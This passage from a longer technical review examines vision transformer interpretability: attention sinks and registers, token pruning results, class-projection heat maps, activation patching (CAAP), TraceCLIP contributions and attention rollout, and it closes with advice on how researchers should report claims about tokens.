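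Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*. Pruning deletes tokens partway through the network to save computation. For each image, they tested 1,000 random selections of about 10% of the 441 patch tokens, running the remaining blocks on each selection and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. Most of the models have a CLS token, and some also have registers. Pruning leaves these tokens in place. SigLIP 2 has neither, so its sinks form on patch tokens, which pruning can delete.

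| Model | Tokens kept besides the random patches | Same prediction, pruned after block 6 | Same prediction, pruned after block 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | CLS token and four registers | 49.36% | 55.20% |
| DINOv3 | None | 3.86% | 36.02% |
| SigLIP 2 | None | 8.69% | 38.78% |
| SigLIP 2 | Five random patch tokens | 11.71% | 43.54% |
| SigLIP 2 | Five highest-norm patch tokens | 36.60% | 65.95% |
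| SigLIP 2 | An added register with the high activations moved into it | 30.86% | 65.88% |
| SigLIP 2 | An added register without them | 8.74% | 39.34% |

Predictions in the DINOv3 rows collapsed because later blocks could no longer attend to the deleted tokens. Losing the CLS input can't have been the cause, because the classifier used only the average of the remaining patch tokens. The controls for SigLIP 2 show that a few extra patches or an empty token can't replace the sinks.

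Both findings can be true because the interventions act at different depths. In CLIP, Lu and colleagues replaced sinks at each depth. Replacing the future sinks before they formed did no harm, because other tokens became sinks instead. Soon after the sinks formed, replacing them lowered performance slightly, and replacing the possible substitutes as well lowered it considerably. Replacement improved performance only in the late blocks. The network seems to need some sinks through its middle blocks, but by the end they mainly draw the CLS token's attention away from the patches.

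The pruning results show a similar change with depth. Deleting DINOv3's CLS token and registers cost 45.5 percentage points after block 6 but 19.2 after block 9. Pruning is much more drastic than Lu and colleagues' replacement, because it deletes most of the ordinary patch tokens that could make up for a missing sink. Wyatt and colleagues tested only one model without a CLS token or registers, SigLIP 2, so that result may not apply to other such models.

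Neither experiment separates a token's role in storing information from its role as an attention sink, since deleting the token removes both. The balance between the two roles probably differs between models. CLIP's small value vectors and its gains from late replacement suggest that its high-norm tokens contribute little useful content near the end of the network. In DINOv2 giant with registers, the register part alone comes closer to reproducing the CLS token's output than the patch part does, which would be hard to explain if the registers held the same content for every image. A direct test would swap the registers between two images, as researchers have done with CLS tokens, and check whether each prediction changes to match the image the registers came from.

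### What this changes about patches and the CLS token

In the simplest picture, each patch token builds up information about the image and the CLS token collects it at the end. High-norm tokens complicate this because they can hold much of the image-level information while making up a tiny share of the patches. Suppose that 2.37% of the patch tokens in the aircraft images were high-norm, as in Darcet and colleagues' norm measurements. The average accuracy over all patch tokens would be

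$$0.9763 \times 17.1\% + 0.0237 \times 79.1\% \approx 18.6\%,$$

which is only 1.5 points above the figure for ordinary tokens. A researcher who saw only this average would conclude that patch tokens carry almost no information about the aircraft model, although a few carry nearly as much as the CLS token.

Averaging the tokens' states before probing can cause the opposite error. If 2.37% of the tokens have state vectors ten times as long as the others, they contribute about a fifth of the total length in the average. Much of a successful probe's accuracy may then come from these few tokens, unless the model normalises each token first.

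Knockout experiments can also miss the tokens that store most of the image-level information. Suppose a researcher stops the CLS token from attending to ordinary patches in the last block of DINOv2 giant, and the CLS output barely changes. The CLS token may have already received all its information, or it may still be receiving some from the registers. To distinguish these cases, the researcher would need to separately knock out the registers, or the high-norm patch tokens in a model without registers.

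The same problem affects the evidence on how patch tokens share class information. Vilas and colleagues found that patch tokens could share it without the CLS token, but their knockout treated all links between patch tokens alike. The information might have spread evenly from patch to patch, or a few high-norm tokens might have relayed it. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in a Base model trained with labels, so such tokens might relay class information in the ViT-B/32 that Vilas and colleagues studied, but no evidence yet shows that they do.

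The hub tokens in *FlowCut* may also be high-norm tokens, since some strongly attended tokens in that paper had very small value vectors, as CLIP's sinks do.

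## What can token-level findings say about which part of the image mattered?

Each patch token belongs to one square of the image, so researchers can lay token scores over a photograph as a heat map. If the tokens over a zebra score highest for "zebra", it is tempting to conclude that the model recognised the animal from those pixels. That conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence:

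| Claim | Meaning | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The token's state contains the class | A probe or class projection |
| Use | The model takes the class from that token | Replacing or deleting the token's state partway through the network |
| Source | The image patch at that position caused the prediction | Changing the patch's pixels |

The counting network showed that either the content claim or the use claim can be true without the other. The source claim can fail even when both are true, because a token's position determines only its starting content, and anything attention adds later may come from elsewhere in the image.

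### A copied class signal

Suppose an image has two patches, one of stripes and one of grass. In block 6, the grass token copies the "zebra" signal from the stripes token. In block 12, the CLS token attends to both, and the model predicts "zebra" if at least one of them has the signal.

After block 6, a probe can decode the class from either of the two tokens. Deleting one changes nothing because the other still supplies the signal, but deleting both makes the model fail.

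The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among contributors, deals with this redundancy by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. Let $v$ be 1 if the model answers correctly with a given set of tokens intact and 0 otherwise. Then $v(\text{stripes}) = v(\text{grass}) = v(\text{both}) = 1$, $v(\text{neither}) = 0$, and the stripes token's share is

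$$\tfrac12\,[v(\text{stripes}) - v(\text{neither})] + \tfrac12\,[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{grass})] = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12.$$

The grass token gets the other half. This split fairly describes the tokens in block 12, where the two copies are interchangeable, but it is wrong about which part of the image mattered. If a researcher paints over the stripes before block 1, there is no signal to copy and the model fails, while painting over the grass does no harm.

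| Test | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Probe after block 6 | Finds "zebra" | Finds "zebra" |
| Delete only this token after block 6 | No change | No change |
| Shapley share of the token after block 6 | ½ | ½ |
| Paint over only this patch in the image | Model fails | No change |
| Shapley share of the patch's pixels | 1 | 0 |

Both Shapley calculations are correct, but they give different shares because one removes tokens after the copying and the other removes pixels before it.

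In real photographs, the grass itself may also be evidence for the class. The background tokens that Vilas and colleagues studied still predicted the class fairly often after the object's tokens were removed. Decoding "zebra" from a grass token therefore doesn't show how much of the signal was copied from the zebra and how much comes from the surroundings.

### Heat maps from decoded patch tokens

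Schaffer and colleagues tested whether class projection produces maps that mark the object. They scored each patch by its token's logit for the correct class. For models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, they used the similarity between the patch's projected token and the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

They then averaged the scores of the object's tokens ($S_{\text{obj}}$) and of the background tokens ($S_{\text{bg}}$), counting a token as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lay inside the object's outline. A map is aligned if the object scores higher and inverted if the background does. If the two are about equal, the map is uninformative. For a whole model, the score $A$ is the share of images in which the object scores higher:

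$$A = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}.$$

Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if $A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. For most models they decoded the second-to-last block, because the loss doesn't act on the final patch states. On PartImageNet++, a set of ImageNet photographs with object outlines, 19 of 25 classifiers were aligned, two were in between and four were inverted. Every image-and-caption model was inverted. Some examples are:

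| Model | $A$ | Accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-S/16, trained on ImageNet alone | 98.4% | 89.7% |
| DINOv2 Large | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | Not reported |

The two small models have the same size and patch size, were trained on the same dataset and are about equally accurate, but their maps are opposite. An inverted map therefore doesn't indicate a poor classifier. The maps also differ just as much between the ordinary ViT-B/16 and the sharpness-aware one, whose training method favours weights that tolerate small changes.

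Schaffer and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Token length isn't responsible, because replacing logits with cosine similarity, which ignores length, changed DeiT-S/16's score only from 1.4% to 1.3%. Register tokens have no consistent effect. They raised $A$ from 75.6% to 96.8% in DINOv2 giant but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in DINOv2 Large. For the caption-trained models, they tried a loss that scores each image-caption pair separately, and the result was still inverted (22.5%).

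A single score can also hide differences between classes. In the second-to-last block of DINOv2 Large, the maps were inverted for animals and uninformative for other classes. In the last block, they were uninformative for animals and aligned for the other classes.

These maps test only the content claim, and only narrowly. As with any class projection, a low score doesn't show that the class is absent. The score also uses only the correct class's logit, whereas a prediction depends on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all of a token's logits would raise its score without changing the class it predicts. $A$ counts only which side is higher, so a model could reach 98% with tiny differences, or with background tokens that rank the correct class first nearly as often as object tokens do.

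### Different maps from different training seeds

To find out what determines the type of map, Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-block transformers on artificial images. Each image was 20 pixels wide and consisted of random noise with an 8-pixel object at a random place. They used 66 settings for classifiers and 81 for models that match an image with a paired vector, as CLIP does with captions. For each setting, they trained models with three random seeds.

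How much the object varied relative to the background noise had the largest effect. Classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the background varied more than the object, inverted maps when it varied less, and uninformative maps when the two varied by similar amounts. The matching models tended to produce inverted maps at both extremes and aligned maps in the middle.

These were only tendencies. In one matching setting, the three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one uninformative model, even though the task, architecture and data distribution were the same. The evidence on seeds comes only from these small networks. The published models differ in training recipe as well as seed, so we can't tell whether a second DeiT-S/16 trained the same way would also be inverted.

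### How equal predictions can produce opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also use a model small enough to solve by hand to prove that the loss can't determine the type of map. In the model, an image is a row of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, is the object, and its value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for class $i$. The others are background noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every class.

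The evidence for class $i$ at position $n$ is

$$e_{i,n} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{p_i(z_n)}{p_0(z_n)},$$

where $z_n$ is the number at that position, $p_i$ is the probability density for an object of class $i$ and $p_0$ is the density for background. The evidence is therefore proportional to how much more likely the number is under class $i$ than as background. The best possible classifier adds this evidence over all positions, $v_i = \sum_n e_{i,n}$, and gives class $i$ the logit $\log v_i + \beta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is a constant for the class.

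A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly. Each patch token starts with its own evidence for every class, and the CLS token starts with none. The layer attends equally to all tokens, and its value matrix multiplies their content by $(N+1)\alpha$, so it adds $\alpha v_i$ to every token. The classifier divides by $\alpha$ before taking the logarithm. For class $i$, this gives:

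$$\text{CLS token: } \log v_i + \beta_i \qquad\qquad \text{patch token } n\text{: } \log\!\left(v_i + \frac{e_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

The CLS logit doesn't contain $\alpha$, so every permitted value gives the same predictions and loss. In the patch logit, the token's own evidence counts in its favour when $\alpha$ is positive and against it when $\alpha$ is negative. Theorem 1 covers $\alpha > 0$ and $\alpha \le -1$ because the argument of the logarithm may be negative for values in between.

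In a simplified example, the object's position has evidence 7 for the correct class, three background positions have 1 each, and $\beta_i$ is 0, so $v_i = 10$:

| $\alpha$ | CLS logit | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | log 17 = 2.83 | log 11 = 2.40 | Aligned |
| −1 | 2.30 | log 3 = 1.10 | log 9 = 2.20 | Inverted |
| 100 | 2.30 | log 10.07 = 2.31 | log 10.01 = 2.30 | Uninformative |

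In a particular image, a background number may happen to look more like the object than the object does. The theorem therefore concerns averages. The proof compares the object's number $x$ with one background number $y$ and writes $L(x)$ and $L(y)$ for how much more likely each is as an object than as background. Swapping the two numbers reverses the gap between their scores, which allows Schaffer and colleagues to write the expected gap as an average of terms that each have the sign of

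$$\alpha\,\big(L(x)-L(y)\big)^2.$$

The square is never negative, so if the class differs from the background at all, the object scores higher on average for every positive $\alpha$ and lower for every $\alpha \le -1$. As $|\alpha|$ grows, the gap shrinks to zero in every image.

When $\alpha = -1$, the attention layer subtracts the total evidence from every token, so each patch token is left with the negative of the summed evidence from all the other positions. The object's token therefore contains nothing about the object, and even a trained probe could not recover the class from it. The background tokens do contain the class, even though the object's number is the only part of the image that depends on it. The CLS token has still received the object's evidence in full.

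The toy model has one attention layer, one object patch and one number per patch. Its tokens must have at least one more dimension than there are classes, but a Base model has only 768 dimensions for ImageNet's thousand classes. The classifier's logarithm is also unusual, but Schaffer and colleagues show that removing it doesn't change the predicted class or the three types of map, though the probabilities are no longer exact.

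A larger difference between the toy and real models is that the toy model's decoded tokens come after the last exchange of information between tokens, so the model never uses them. Most maps of real models come from the second-to-last block, whose tokens the CLS token can still attend to. Real models showed the same type of map in both of their last two blocks, which makes the comparison more reasonable. But the theorem shows only that all three types are possible at the lowest loss, and doesn't explain why DeiT-S/16 has one type and ViT-B/16 another.

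### Masking the highest-scoring patches

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* scored each image patch in a ViT-B/16 by the cosine similarity between its token and the CLS token. The highest-scoring patches were mostly in the background, and masking them in the input image didn't lower accuracy.

A researcher who used the similarity map to find what mattered would therefore have picked out pixels the model didn't need. The highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's bounding box in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional ResNet scored against its own pooled features. Adding registers didn't raise the 42.7% figure (it was 41.5% with them).

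Schaffer and colleagues found aligned maps in ordinary ViT-B/16 models, but they used a different measure. They averaged agreement with one class direction over regions, while the masking study compared whole states and looked at the highest scores. The same model can give an aligned map by one measure and a misleading one by the other, so the two results may not conflict.

Masking the pixels doesn't show whether the CLS token reads from those background tokens. A masked patch still has a token in the network, and that token can still collect information about the object from other patches. To test whether the CLS token uses the background tokens, a researcher would need to replace their states in a late block and leave the image unchanged.

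The paper attributes the pattern to long-range attention, which lets information about the object spread into the background. Restricting attention in a small model to windows of size 4 in every block raised the share of images whose top patch fell inside the object's box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. The increase fits the copying example, although the weaker model may also differ in other ways.

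### Patching before the tokens have mixed

If copying makes late tokens misleading, researchers could intervene earlier, while each token still mainly describes its own object. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, developed a method called CAAP for this purpose. Its steps are:

1. Run the model on the photograph and on a blank white image, and store the token states.
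2. Choose a patch and its eight neighbours, and take their states from the photograph's run for the first two-thirds of the blocks (16 of 24 in a Large model).
3. Insert these states into the blank image's run and let the CLS token read from the mixture.
4. Record the score for the class, and repeat for every patch.

CAAP has advantages over both decoding and simple pixel tests. Deleting one patch from a photograph may change nothing because other patches contain similar evidence, while pasting one patch into a blank image removes the context that normally affects how the network processes it. CAAP preserves that context in the inserted states. The model's own later blocks then process those states, so the method doesn't require a token to store the class in the final classifier's format.

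The choice of depth also has some support. In the four Large models that Izadi and colleagues examined, patches attended more strongly to the rest of their own object, relative to other regions, in the middle blocks than in earlier or later ones. When the researchers varied the block at which the patching stopped, the maps did best on deletion and insertion tests if it stopped at an intermediate depth.

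In the deletion test, a researcher replaces pixels with a constant value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the score for the class. A good map makes the score fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. The results for two Large models include these:

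| Map | ViT-L/16, deletion | ViT-L/16, insertion | DeiT3-L/16, deletion | DeiT3-L/16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 42.67 | 73.42 | 31.56 | 64.84 |
| Pasting the same patches into a blank image | 55.63 | 69.51 | 33.33 | 64.50 |
| Libra IxG+, based on gradients | 51.92 | 71.14 | 33.72 | 69.49 |
| Transformer Attribution, based on attention and gradients | 53.99 | 68.75 | 37.36 | 66.48 |
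| Attention rollout | 67.69 | 56.11 | 58.80 | 53.27 |

For ViT-L/16, CAAP did best on both tests, and inserting internal states worked much better than pasting pixels. For DeiT3-L/16, inserting internal states was barely better than pasting pixels, and Libra IxG+ beat CAAP on the insertion test. The reported uncertainty is about one point, so the size of the advantage over pasting pixels clearly depends on the model.

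CAAP most directly supports a version of the use claim, that the model can get the class from these states when no other token competes with them. The model may not have needed them for its original prediction on the photograph. In the copying example, CAAP would give the stripes and the grass the same full score, because the inserted grass states already include the copy. If the model needed both stripes and a hoof to predict "zebra", neither would score well alone. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't fully capture such interactions.

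The deletion test can help check the source claim because it removes pixels. If copied signals had filled the top of CAAP's ranking with background patches, deleting those patches would have barely lowered the class score, and the area under the deletion curve would have been larger. The small area for ViT-L/16 suggests that this doesn't usually happen. But the test evaluates whole rankings and averages over many images, so it can't establish that a particular patch caused a particular prediction. Heavily masked images are also unlike the training images, which may lower the class score regardless of what evidence was removed.

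### Adding up what each patch writes to the CLS token

Another remedy is to decode what a patch token passes to the CLS token, rather than the state that the patch token keeps. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, did this for CLIP by isolating one patch's part of the CLS token's attention update. For patch $i$ in block $\ell$, they compute

$$C_i^\ell = \sum_h W_{\text{proj}}\,A_{0i}^{\ell,h}\,W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\,\text{LN}(x_i^\ell).$$

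Here $A_{0i}^{\ell,h}$ is the CLS token's attention weight on patch $i$ in head $h$, $x_i^\ell$ is the patch's state as it enters the attention layer, and $W_{OV}^{\ell,h}$ turns that state into the head's output. $W_{\text{proj}}$ then maps the sum into the space where CLIP compares images with text.

Liu and colleagues compared these contributions with other signals from the last block of CLIP ViT-B/16, using COCO photographs with boxes around the objects:

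| Signal | Objects named correctly from the patches in their box | Highest-scoring patch inside the box | Average score inside the box minus outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch state | 11.3% | 19.9% | −0.042 |
| Attention layer's output for the patch token | 35.7% | 48.9% | 0.091 |
| The same output after adding the old state | 15.1% | 19.2% | −0.043 |
| Patch's contribution to the CLS token | 43.1% | 65.7% | 0.275 |

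The negative figures are consistent with the inverted maps that Schaffer and colleagues found in CLIP. The inversion disappears when Liu and colleagues decode contributions, and it returns when the old state is added to the attention output. So in this model, the CLS token could get its class information mainly from the object's tokens even though the map of patch states is inverted.

The toy model shows why decoding contributions can be safer. In this model, a patch contributes $\alpha e_{i,n}$ to the CLS token, and the classifier divides by $\alpha$, leaving $e_{i,n}$. With the linear version of the classifier, the object's contribution is therefore larger on average for every $\alpha$, even when the map of patch states is inverted.

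These contributions are good evidence for the use claim at one attention layer, because the contributions of all tokens add up exactly to that layer's update of the CLS token. They don't include what the CLS token received in earlier blocks. The patches may also contribute only a small part of the update when much of it comes from registers, as in the largest DINOv2 models. A token's contribution also doesn't predict the effect of removing that token, because the attention weights of the other tokens would change.

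The source claim needs more evidence, because if the CLS token attended equally to the stripes and the grass after the copying, their contributions would also be equal. Liu and colleagues' diagnostic experiments measure localisation, not the effect of deleting pixels. A map that stays inside the object's box is useful for labelling regions, and their full method improved average scores on eight segmentation benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.5 points over earlier training-free methods. But if a model recognised zebras partly by the acacia trees around them, an accurate map of its evidence would extend beyond the box.

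### Aggregating attention over blocks

CAAP and contributions both stop at the token that supplies the class, even if that token got it from another. Aggregating attention over blocks tries to follow the information back to where it began. In attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, a researcher averages the attention weights over heads, mixes in each token's old state in equal proportion, and multiplies the resulting tables:

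$$R = \tilde A_L \tilde A_{L-1} \cdots \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_\ell = \tfrac12(A_\ell + I).$$

The CLS token's row of $R$ then gives each input patch a share.

In the copying example, suppose that in block 6 the grass token attends only to the stripes token and the stripes token attends only to itself, and that the CLS token later attends equally to both. If we ignore all other blocks, rollout treats the grass token as half grass and half stripes, so it reassigns half of that token's share to the stripes. The stripes patch then gets 75% of the two patches' total, and the grass patch gets 25%. This is closer to the correct split of 100% and 0% than the equal shares from the token-level Shapley calculation.

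The remaining error arises because rollout doesn't account for what the tokens contain. It counts the grass token's own half, even though that half has nothing to do with zebras. It also leaves out the size of value vectors and the effect of MLP layers, and it produces the same map for every class.

Rollout is designed to trace information back to image patches, as the source claim requires, but it did poorly on the deletion and insertion tests. In ViT-L/16, it had the largest area under the deletion curve of the ten methods that Izadi and colleagues compared, meaning that the class score stayed highest on average as they deleted its top-ranked pixels. In DeiT3-L/16, its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in only 3.12% of images. Tokens that attract much attention but pass on little information may partly explain these poor results.

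Adding class information helps considerably. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's Transformer Attribution also follows relevance through the attention layers, but uses gradients to focus on one class. It reduced the deletion area from 67.69 to 53.99 in ViT-L/16 and from 58.80 to 37.36 in DeiT3-L/16. Tracing information back through the blocks can therefore give some evidence of which pixels mattered, if the method accounts for what information moved as well as how much attention each token received.

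### What a claim about a token should report

A claim about what tokens contain should name the trained model, the block, the token positions and the decoding method. It should also include a baseline, such as the same tokens in an earlier block. Maps can differ between classes and training seeds, so a single average for one trained model is weak evidence about vision transformers in general.

To claim that a model uses the information in a token, researchers should report what they replaced the token with, at which block, and how the model's output changed. They should also replace other tokens that may hold the same information, separately and together, because replacing only one can miss a signal the model depends on, as the copying example shows. Inserting a state into a blank context can show that the state is sufficient there, but not that the original prediction needed it.

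To show that part of an image mattered, researchers need to change the image itself. Painting over a patch tests whether the model's output depends on it, and placing the object on an unrelated background helps distinguish copied class information from real evidence in the surroundings. Researchers should report how they filled the changed area and compare the effect with that of changing random areas of the same size.

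For the zebra photograph, a sound report might read: "After block 10, a linear probe can decode 'zebra' from the grass tokens. Replacing those tokens with average states does not change the predicted class, but replacing them together with the zebra's tokens does. Painting over the zebra in the image changes the predicted class, but painting over the grass does not."
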